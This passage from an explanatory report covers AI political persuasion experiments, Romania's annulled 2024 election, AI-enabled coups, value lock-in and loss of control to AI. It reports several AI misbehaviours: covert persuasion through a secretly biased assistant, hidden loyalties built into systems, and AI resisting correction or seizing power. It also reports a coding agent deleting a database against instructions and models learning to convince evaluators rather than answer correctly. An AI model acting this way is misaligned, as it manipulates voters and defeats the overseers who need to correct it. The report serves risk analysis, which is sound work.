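Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, because the comparison group talked to the other side's chatbot. The change from before to after the conversation was smaller, at 2.1 points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, said of the American results that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own candidate, which is a fair description of nearly everyone in the experiment. A change of about two in a hundred is still larger than the usual effect of campaign advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point of vote choice.

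### Professionals, and what is left ten months later

A small effect from AI might matter little if human campaigners already persuade people as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and gave the humans most of the advantages. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. A later study used 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the AI by almost 13. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters tried again and moved opinion by 9.7 points.

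The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write shorter messages more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This fits the earlier finding that the number of claims accounts for most of the persuasive effect. Participants were also poor judges of whether those claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

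In September 2026 the same researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the AI changed some minds for a long time, but if a campaign held its conversations in January, most of their effect would be gone by November.

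### Why a campaign would get less than an experiment

In all of these studies, the researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when nobody arranges the conversation. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

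The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, although the researchers had picked the subject because it connects to many others, such as jobs and personal finances. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to only 60%. Another reason is that a passing remark persuades much less than ten minutes of argument. Even if the effect came entirely from that 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, less than a sixth of the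 effect of the open conversation. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar hidden instruction, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

This result is the sceptics' best evidence, and it should reduce the worry that an assistant could change a country's politics by slipping political remarks into conversations about unrelated topics, such as dinner. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot which party to vote for, since they start the political conversation themselves. The result also covers only one policy, and the assistant had to avoid arousing suspicion.

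Scarce attention also limits open persuasion. The conversations with debaters and their AI rivals lasted a median of 14 minutes, and strangers who aren't being paid may not talk for that long. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Eight quite different persuasion techniques all worked, raising signatures by 16.2 to 23.7 points. If technique matters that little, the hard part is probably getting people to engage with the chatbot.

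Experiments also usually test only one side's messages, whereas in a campaign the other side replies and can use the same models. If two campaigns reach similar numbers of voters with equally good chatbots, most of the effect cancels out.

Persuading someone changes an election result only if that person votes. Most of the Americans in the study by Lin and colleagues already said they were certain to vote, so their ratings could hardly rise. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Among Trump supporters, the corresponding difference was 4.0 points. Similarly, the extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, and the techniques that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced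 most signatures. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by using it to argue with its opponents, though voting takes more effort than signing a petition online.

### From percentage points to votes

Poland's 2025 presidential runoff gives a sense of scale. Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by about 370,000 votes out of 20.8 million. Suppose the losing side had run a persuasive chatbot, and make four assumptions, most of them generous to the chatbot:

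- One conversation immediately raises support for its candidate by 5 percentage points, about the before-and-after change for Carney in Canada.
- A third of that remains after a month.
- Every vote gained comes from the rival, so each one changes the margin by two.
- Everyone who has the conversation goes on to vote.

The change in the margin is then 2 × voters × share reached × effect × share of the effect remaining. If the chatbot talks to 5% of voters one month before the election, the margin changes by 2 × 20.8 million × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 35,000 votes.

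| Scenario | Voters reached | Effect on election day | Change in margin | Share of the actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, a month before | 5% | 1.7 points | 35,000 | 9% |
| Campaign chatbot, the day before | 5% | 5 points | 104,000 | 28% |
| A month before, and the rival's chatbot reaches 4% | 1% net | 1.7 points | 7,000 | 2% |
| Secret bias in an assistant that half of voters use | 50% | 1 point | 208,000 | 56% |

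The campaign would have needed about 11 million conversations, held a month before the vote, to close the gap. That is more than one for every two voters, which seems out of reach for any campaign.

Some elections are much closer. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If each conversation had the smaller American effect of about 2 points, and a third of that effect again remained, around 40,000 conversations would have covered that margin, reaching fewer than one in a hundred of Florida's voters. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, so a campaign would have had to spread its conversations over every state that might have been close.

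The last row of the table is the most speculative. It uses the 1-point estimate from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but the true effect could be zero, and opinions about a presidential candidate are probably firmer than opinions about basic income. Still, the row shows why even a weak effect could matter. The company behind a popular assistant already reaches voters through it, while a campaign has to find them one conversation at a time.

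### Operations seen so far

Most known influence operations do something simpler than hold long conversations. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

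In both campaigns AI made the material cheaper to produce, but whatever reach the operators had came from older methods, such as using a plausible institution or finding an editor willing to run an article. Official denials show that people noticed the Russian claims, but they are weak evidence that anyone changed their vote. None of the experiments or operations described here shows that AI has changed who won an election.

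Two developments could make these operations more like the experiments. First, covert operators and ordinary campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders. The second development is the coordinated swarm, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). A swarm is a large set of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that work together and adjust to how people respond. It could make a fringe opinion look widely shared, so that people adopt it because others seem to hold it. The article is a warning about what swarms could do and does not measure their effect on votes. The one-to-one experiments do not measure this effect either, because they test how persuasive arguments are rather than how people respond when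 an opinion seems popular.

### Who gains control

When a chatbot changes votes, power normally goes to whoever gave the chatbot its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two groups that could benefit. One group has the money to deploy the best systems widely, and includes large companies, campaigns and governments. The other is the firms that build the systems, which can decide what positions their models argue for. Those firms would gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the systems.

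The second group seems more worrying because so much depends on reach. In one clumsy example, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the remarks were so out of place. A subtler bias would be harder to spot, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests it would also persuade less.

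Cheap persuasion could instead spread power by helping a small charity or a local campaign compete with richer opponents. The result with Llama 3.1 8B means that a group with little money can have a persuasive model that nobody can withdraw, but so can an extremist group or a foreign intelligence service.

For control to pass to the AI itself, several more conditions would have to hold. The system would need a political aim its operators had not chosen, either because training had produced one or because they had told it to win and let it decide what to campaign for. It would have to pursue that aim consistently across a very large number of conversations, and the operators would have to miss this or be unable to stop it. The votes it won would also have to weaken people's ability to correct it, for example by electing a government that removed the rules on AI. An unintended bias is not enough.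 The chatbots that made more false claims for right-leaning candidates may have biased the argument without anyone intending it, but the researchers could see the problem, change the instructions or switch the models off.

The researchers chose which side the model argued for in all of the persuasion experiments, so none of them tests whether a model has such an aim. An AI that did have one might also find an electorate an inefficient target. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a smaller target, the people who audit the system. There may be only a few dozen of them, and they already read what the system writes as part of their job, so nobody has to pay them extra to read it.

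## Can a manipulated election be undone?

If someone manipulates an election, with or without AI, three things may need repair: the result, the acts of the government it produced, and the damage to voters' trust and to the information they share. A court can cancel a result quickly, but the government's acts are harder to reverse. A new parliament can repeal a law, but it usually cannot revoke a pardon or undo a war, and judges appointed by a wrongly elected president may serve for decades. Nobody can order people to trust elections again, and an unpopular remedy may reduce trust more than the manipulation did.

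### Romania's annulled election

Romania held the first round of a presidential election on November 24, 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who ran without a party, unexpectedly came first with 22.94% of the vote. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. On November 28, the country's Supreme Council of National Defence announced that it had seen signs of cyber-attacks on the election. It also said that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labelling his videos as a candidate's. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's statement. On December 6, the court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad were already voting in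 the runoff, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

The court gave three main reasons. Social media algorithms had promoted Georgescu aggressively, his material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and he had reported spending nothing on a campaign that must have cost a lot. The domestic intelligence service reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and that one user had paid around $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu.

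Very little of this evidence concerned AI. The ruling refers to the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), a legal summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gives no example of a chatbot, a fake video or a machine-written post. TikTok uses machine learning to choose what each user sees, but it does so for every candidate's videos. Paid influencers, coordinated accounts and undeclared money don't require AI. The case therefore provides good evidence about how a state copes with online manipulation, but almost none about what AI can do to voters.

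Romania voted again in May 2025. Georgescu was not on the ballot because the electoral bureau had rejected his new candidacy in March and the Constitutional Court had upheld the rejection. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round with 41%. On May 18 Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff by 53.6% to 46.4%. The country replaced the result in less than six months, but voters chose between different candidates in changed circumstances, and nobody can know what they would have decided on December 8.

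### The case against the annulment

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision extreme and stresses that the same court had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier. On November 28, the court had also rejected another challenge because it arrived too late, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes cast* (2024). It is hard to defend to the losing side why a deadline applied to a candidate but not to the court.

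The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets standards for such cases. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said a court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules. The court should name the violations precisely, not rely solely on classified intelligence, and let the affected candidates submit evidence. The commission declined to rule on the Romanian facts, but the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH concludes in *Venice Commission* that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had no chance to answer the accusations. The court found his complaint inadmissible, mainly because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice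 of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. It therefore never decided whether the annulment was justified.

It is also unclear how much the online campaign changed the result. In the official count, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so he would have had to lose roughly a sixth of his votes to miss the runoff. Nobody has shown that TikTok won him that many. But Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, for second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a weak influence could have decided who faced Georgescu in the runoff. Ciolacu, who stood to gain from a new election, called the annulment "the only correct solution", European Interest reported. Georgescu and AUR called it a judicial coup, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute.

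The best argument for the court's decision is that waiting would have made any manipulation harder to correct. If Georgescu had won the runoff, a later finding of manipulation would have meant removing a president-elect or a sitting president, who might by then have signed pardons and appointed officials. But cancelling early also meant relying on intelligence that had been public for only two days, which is a major reason so many people still reject the decision.

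Two years later, Romania has an undisputed president, but Romanians still disagree about what happened. Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, wrote on the anniversary that darkness had fallen over democracy and the country (Dobran, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*). In November 2026 AUR published a report disputing the claim of Russian interference (Cristescu, 2026, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*). President Dan replied that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). A week later he said that Russia had run a disinformation campaign and that Georgescu had benefited from it, and he promised a separate report (24 Канал, 2026, *Російський слід у виборах Румунії*). The two statements are compatible but easy to present as contradictory. Digi24's *Doi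 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) notes that no such report has appeared and cites an analyst who speaks of a "collective trauma". These sources don't distinguish the harm done by the campaign from the harm done by the annulment.

AI might help with this kind of repair. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, and the effects could last two months. In another experiment, a model wrote summary statements for groups who disagreed, and members preferred them to statements written by people. But a chatbot can pass on an agreed account of the facts only if somebody has established one.

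### Legal tests and deadlines elsewhere

European standards let a court annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". The Venice Commission thinks that requiring proof of an actual effect would set the bar too high, but it wants "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. Countries put the line in different places:

| Country | What the law or the courts require |
|---|---|
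| Austria | A breach of a rule meant to prevent manipulation, if it could have influenced the result; nobody has to show that anyone cheated |
| Germany | A concrete and not entirely remote possibility that the error changed the allocation of seats; to void a whole election, keeping the result must also seem intolerable |
| Norway | The breach more likely than not affected the result; only the affected municipalities vote again |
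| Mexico | Serious, widespread and systematic violations, fully and objectively proved |
| Malta | The constitution names foreign influence as a ground, if it may reasonably have affected the result |

The commission lists Romania and Norway among the countries that appear to require a probable effect on the outcome, rather than a possible one, before annulling an election. By that standard, the Romanian court should have explained why the online campaign had probably changed the outcome.

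Reruns have worked elsewhere. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential runoff of May 2016 because officials had given results to the media early and had mishandled postal votes. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had narrowly won the first time, won again in December. In 2004 Ukraine's Supreme Court found widespread fraud in a runoff that officials had awarded to Viktor Yanukovych, and Viktor Yushchenko won the rerun. Both cases involved problems with the voting or the counting. A court can often work out how many ballots such problems affected, but it can't determine in the same way why people voted as they did.

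Time is also short. The commission recommends three to five days for filing a complaint and the same for a first decision, with more time for complex disputes over campaigning and money. If a candidate complained about a persuasive chatbot, the judges would want to know how many voters it talked to, what it told them and how much of its effect lasted until election day. If a company ran the chatbot on its own servers, its logs might show the first two, which is better evidence than courts usually get about rumours or leaflets. If a campaign ran an open-weight model privately, the people under suspicion would hold the only logs. Evidence that emerges later may not help, because some countries do not allow annulment once the winner has taken office. The commission would allow it then only in exceptional cases.

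### How a winner makes the result last

Once in office, a winner can make it harder for anyone to remove them. If the opposition has an even chance of winning each election, a government lasts two terms on average. If new rules cut that chance to one in ten, the average rises to ten terms, or forty years with four-year terms, even though the country still holds elections.

Redrawing district maps is one way to manipulate an election. In 2011 Republicans in Wisconsin drew new districts for the state legislature. In 2018 Democrats won about 53% of the votes for the state assembly but only 36 of its 99 seats, although uncontested districts exaggerate the gap. Voters later changed the majority on the state's Supreme Court, whose judges are elected statewide and so were not affected by the district lines. New maps came into use in 2024. Republicans lost the advantage their maps gave them because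 they did not control every institution that could replace those maps.

After winning a parliamentary majority in 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices, gave parliament the power to pick most members of the body that nominates judges, and turned public television into a government mouthpiece. It still lost its majority in 2023. But the president, an ally of the party, could veto the new government's attempts to reverse these changes, and the government lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, narrowly won the presidency in 2025, so the veto stayed with an ally of the party. An influence operation that shifted such a narrow result could have effects long after people had forgotten its messages.

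### AI in place of the people who refuse

Every change of this kind needs people to carry it out, and they sometimes refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside, and they voted to end martial law within about three hours.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, a small group no longer needs thousands of people to cooperate. The paper identifies three risk factors. A head of state or company might deploy AI that is openly loyal to them personally. Someone with access to training might build in a secret loyalty, which stays hidden while the system spreads through the army and the civil service.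 Or a few people might have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The group could start legally, by winning an election and then replacing the officials who would have objected to the next step.

The coup would require AI that can do those jobs and will obey unlawful orders. Institutions would also have to hand over enough of the jobs before anyone objects, and no rival could have comparable systems. Developers could train military AI to refuse orders that break the constitution, and such a system might refuse more firmly than a frightened conscript. But the person giving the orders may also control the system's training, and could then remove the refusal.

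AI can also help people contest a manipulated election. A small opposition party could use it to search spending records or draft a legal challenge within a five-day deadline, and judges could use it to check intelligence claims faster than Romania's judges could in 2024. Summerfield and colleagues list automated fact-checking and better information about citizens' rights among the possible benefits. These uses help most while officials still obey court rulings, and would help much less against a ruler who no longer depended on officials or soldiers.

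### Could a regime last for ever?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values, and an institution that pursues them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper does not predict that anyone will do this.

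A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk must be below about one in 1.4 million. Its founders would have to eliminate nearly every cause of failure, so each step of the argument that a regime could last that long has to be almost certain.

The easiest step is to keep a record of the values. If a stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check, keeping three independent copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong digit to about three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further.

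Someone still has to interpret a record. Francisco Franco spent decades building a dictatorship in Spain and chose King Juan Carlos to continue it, but Spain had a democratic constitution about three years after Franco died in 1975. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that AI systems could apply the founders' intentions to new cases. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. It also notes that death has always limited how long one set of values can stay in power, and that an AI interpreter would remove that limit. The proposal assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the intentions they want. If they get the intentions slightly wrong, the institution will preserve the mistake.

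The AI must also not drift as it learns. The proposed remedy is to keep backups, compare running systems with the originals and restore any that have changed. This works well against random faults but badly against errors that all the copies share, such as misjudging a new technology, because a majority vote helps only when the copies fail independently. Regimes have often fallen through errors of this kind, and a regime that prevents its AI from changing may be worse at noticing them. Its defenders could let the AI learn new facts while keeping its goals fixed, but nobody has shown that the two stay separate over long periods.

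The hardest requirement is safety from rivals and outside shocks. Copies in many places would protect the institution against an earthquake or a fire, but not against another power with equally good AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore make their strongest claim only for the case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. The institutions might fight, and at least one would not last. They might instead divide up resources and stop competing. The essay predicts that this first division would then shape everything that follows, even if they later trade.

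The argument is fairly convincing that AI would remove some causes of change, above all the deaths of rulers and their successors' changes of mind. It is much weaker in showing that AI would remove rivalry and shared error. But a regime does not need to last a million years to be practically irreversible for everyone alive. An AI-supported dictatorship could do that by lasting two centuries, and the case for that possibility does not depend on the argument's more speculative steps about trillions of years.

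### Rulers who use AI and AI that rules

A dictator with an obedient AI police force has taken control from other people, but a person still decides. He can change his mind, negotiate or name a reformer as his heir. His rivals may also steal or sabotage the systems he relies on. By contrast, if an AI enforces a constitution that nobody can amend, no person decides any more, even if people wrote all of it.

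A founder who wants his regime to be permanent has a reason to move control from people to AI. For his rules to outlive him, he has to stop his successors from changing them, which Franco failed to do. The surest way is to give AI the final say and leave no human with the power to overrule it. If he keeps that power for himself, his successor may inherit it.

Control could also pass to AI without the ruler intending it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. The officials and soldiers who could have switched the AI off are the same people who might have refused the plotters' orders.

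## Why might high-level machine intelligence be a step that cannot be taken back?

People could lose control to AI even if nobody attempted a coup. They might adopt high-level machine intelligence because it is useful, come to depend on it, and then find they could no longer correct or stop it. The argument that this loss would be permanent rests on several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

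### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most economically relevant tasks.
2. Companies, governments and armies let these systems do much of the work, including defence and scientific research.
3. The means of reversing course come to depend on the same systems. People need AI to run the power grid, to check what other AI is doing and to plan any return to human work.
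4. Some of the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. Correction would stop them from achieving those aims, so they act to prevent it.

Only the last step needs misaligned aims, since the others could happen with AI that does exactly what its users ask. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems would not need to scheme for influence "if it is freely handed over", and that competition might be enough to bring about the handover. Once AI is faster and cheaper than people, organisations may have to use it widely and cut back on human checks, or lose to rivals that do.

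*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a small example of growing dependence on AI. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That team could resume them next week, but doing so would be much harder once the people who know the work had left.

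If people merely depended on AI systems, going back to doing the work themselves would be difficult, but they could still order it. A government could spend twenty years retraining engineers and doctors, and obedient AI systems would help to teach them. If the systems resisted, the government would need their help to carry out a plan they were trying to defeat. The argument that people would lose control permanently therefore relies heavily on AI systems having misaligned aims, unless people lose so much influence that nobody can order the change.

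Developers can produce such aims by accident. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two ways this happens. First, developers may train a system towards a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

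Neither mistake requires the AI to be conscious or hostile. Pursuing the wrong goal also does not by itself explain why an AI would resist correction. The further argument is that an AI cannot finish its task if people switch it off, so staying in operation is useful for almost any aim, as are money and computing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this reasoning but point out that it does not make every capable AI seek power. Whether a given system would do so depends on how it works and on the limits placed on it.

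They also insist that each step needs its own evidence, since proving that AI can do serious harm does not show that recovery would be impossible. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 90% for each step, it is about 66%. People who differ modestly about every step can therefore differ widely about the conclusion. This calculation covers only one route to irreversible harm. Stix and colleagues argue that even perfectly aligned systems could malfunction, and a malfunction in something society cannot do without might be enough to cause such harm.

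### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave a name to AI that combines a transformative effect with being unstoppable. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
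- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

Prepotence is harder to reach than practical irreversibility because it requires that people could not stop the AI "even if they all agreed". Suppose the great powers have put AI in charge of their armed forces and could undo this only by all switching it off on the same day. If none trusts the others to do it, the change is practically irreversible, because no group has both the will and the means to reverse it. The AI is still not prepotent, since people could stop it if they agreed. Diplomacy could therefore solve this problem, though it would be useless against a prepotent system.

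A system could be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in general, or even having goals. Critch and Krueger list three abilities that might each be enough to make a system prepotent. The first is to outperform the world's best scientists and engineers, working together, at research and industry. The second is to copy itself and use up resources faster than people can respond, much as a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it. The third is to persuade whole nations to give up control of their resources. HLMI in the strong sense used by Grace and colleagues, where machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, would come close to having the first ability. A system that only matched an average adult might have none of the three.

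A system can also become prepotent after people have started using it. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group deploys a powerful AI that lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the AI finds it. The result is a system that nobody decided to build. Even a careful test before release would have missed the danger, because the AI still lacked the ability at that point.

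Critch and Krueger think a prepotent system would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care. People need clean air, water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on Mars or under the sea. Most large changes to the Earth would leave it unable to support people, just as a planet chosen at random would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison with a random planet is weaker than it looks, because developers train AI systems on human writing, select the ones that people find useful and throw out many that behave badly. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on how much effort goes into safety, but they do not say how much would be enough. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when AI that people can stop could provide great benefits.

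### When has someone lost control?

Definitions of loss of control differ most over whether people could get control back. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition covers scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so it includes some cases where people could still recover it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to last. A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it even more broadly.

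| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Could people regain control easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control | No |
| Safety report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control | No, only at extreme cost if at all |
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Among other things, AI acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope | Possibly |

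Stix and colleagues compare the two definitions using a real case, in which a coding system deleted a company's entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the EU's wording, because the users could not reliably direct the system. It is not one under the safety report's wording, because they easily regained control. Experts may therefore disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened even if they agree on all the facts.

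The broad definition is more useful to a regulator who wants companies to report small failures before larger ones occur. It says little about whether HLMI would be irreversible, because even a hundred wiped databases could all be restored from backups. The 2026 safety report also limits its main discussion to active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight. It treats passive loss, where people rely on AI too much, mostly as a separate subject.

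### Twelve scenarios on one scale

Stix and colleagues tried to get beyond definitions by comparing the events researchers worry about. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. Of these 12, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

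The scheme classifies scenarios by severity and persistence into three degrees. Deviations are easily contained and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a limit that Stix and colleagues took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, while strict loss of control is permanent.

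The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of them is a deviation. Researchers either rarely write about small losses of control in enough detail or do not consider them worth a scenario.

The scheme has a serious weakness for judging irreversibility because it has no separate measure of persistence. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, arguing that harm which is harder to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more. That is reasonable for a blackout, but it means that a scenario always gets the same score on both. The scheme therefore cannot represent an AI administration that runs a prosperous country and that nobody can ever remove, an outcome that would be extremely persistent but might cause no economic damage. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.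 They say economic damage may not be the ideal measure and invite others to find a better one.

A graded scale is still better than a single line between safety and catastrophe, because it lets people prepare for failures they can recover from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain the harm.

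### What researchers have forecast

The best-known forecasts of HLMI come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For the first, in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Critch and Krueger report that the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The 9 years ended in 2025 without HLMI, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

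The survey also asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. These answers do not measure the risk of people permanently losing control to AI, because a respondent might expect extinction through a war in which people gave all the orders, or expect people to lose control to an AI that treated them well.

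Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey from the year before. When they asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so a change of wording moved the date by 69 years. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. It seems safest to conclude that many AI researchers consider disaster a real possibility, and to put little weight on the exact years.

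Those surveys came before the advances of 2026, and newer dates often come from companies with an interest in the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target for automating one occupation, not a forecast of HLMI. The 2026 safety report is more cautious and says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

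### What AI can do in late 2026

In February 2026, the safety report concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. Among other weaknesses, agents failed at long tasks and lost track of what they had done. Agents have since become better at long tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

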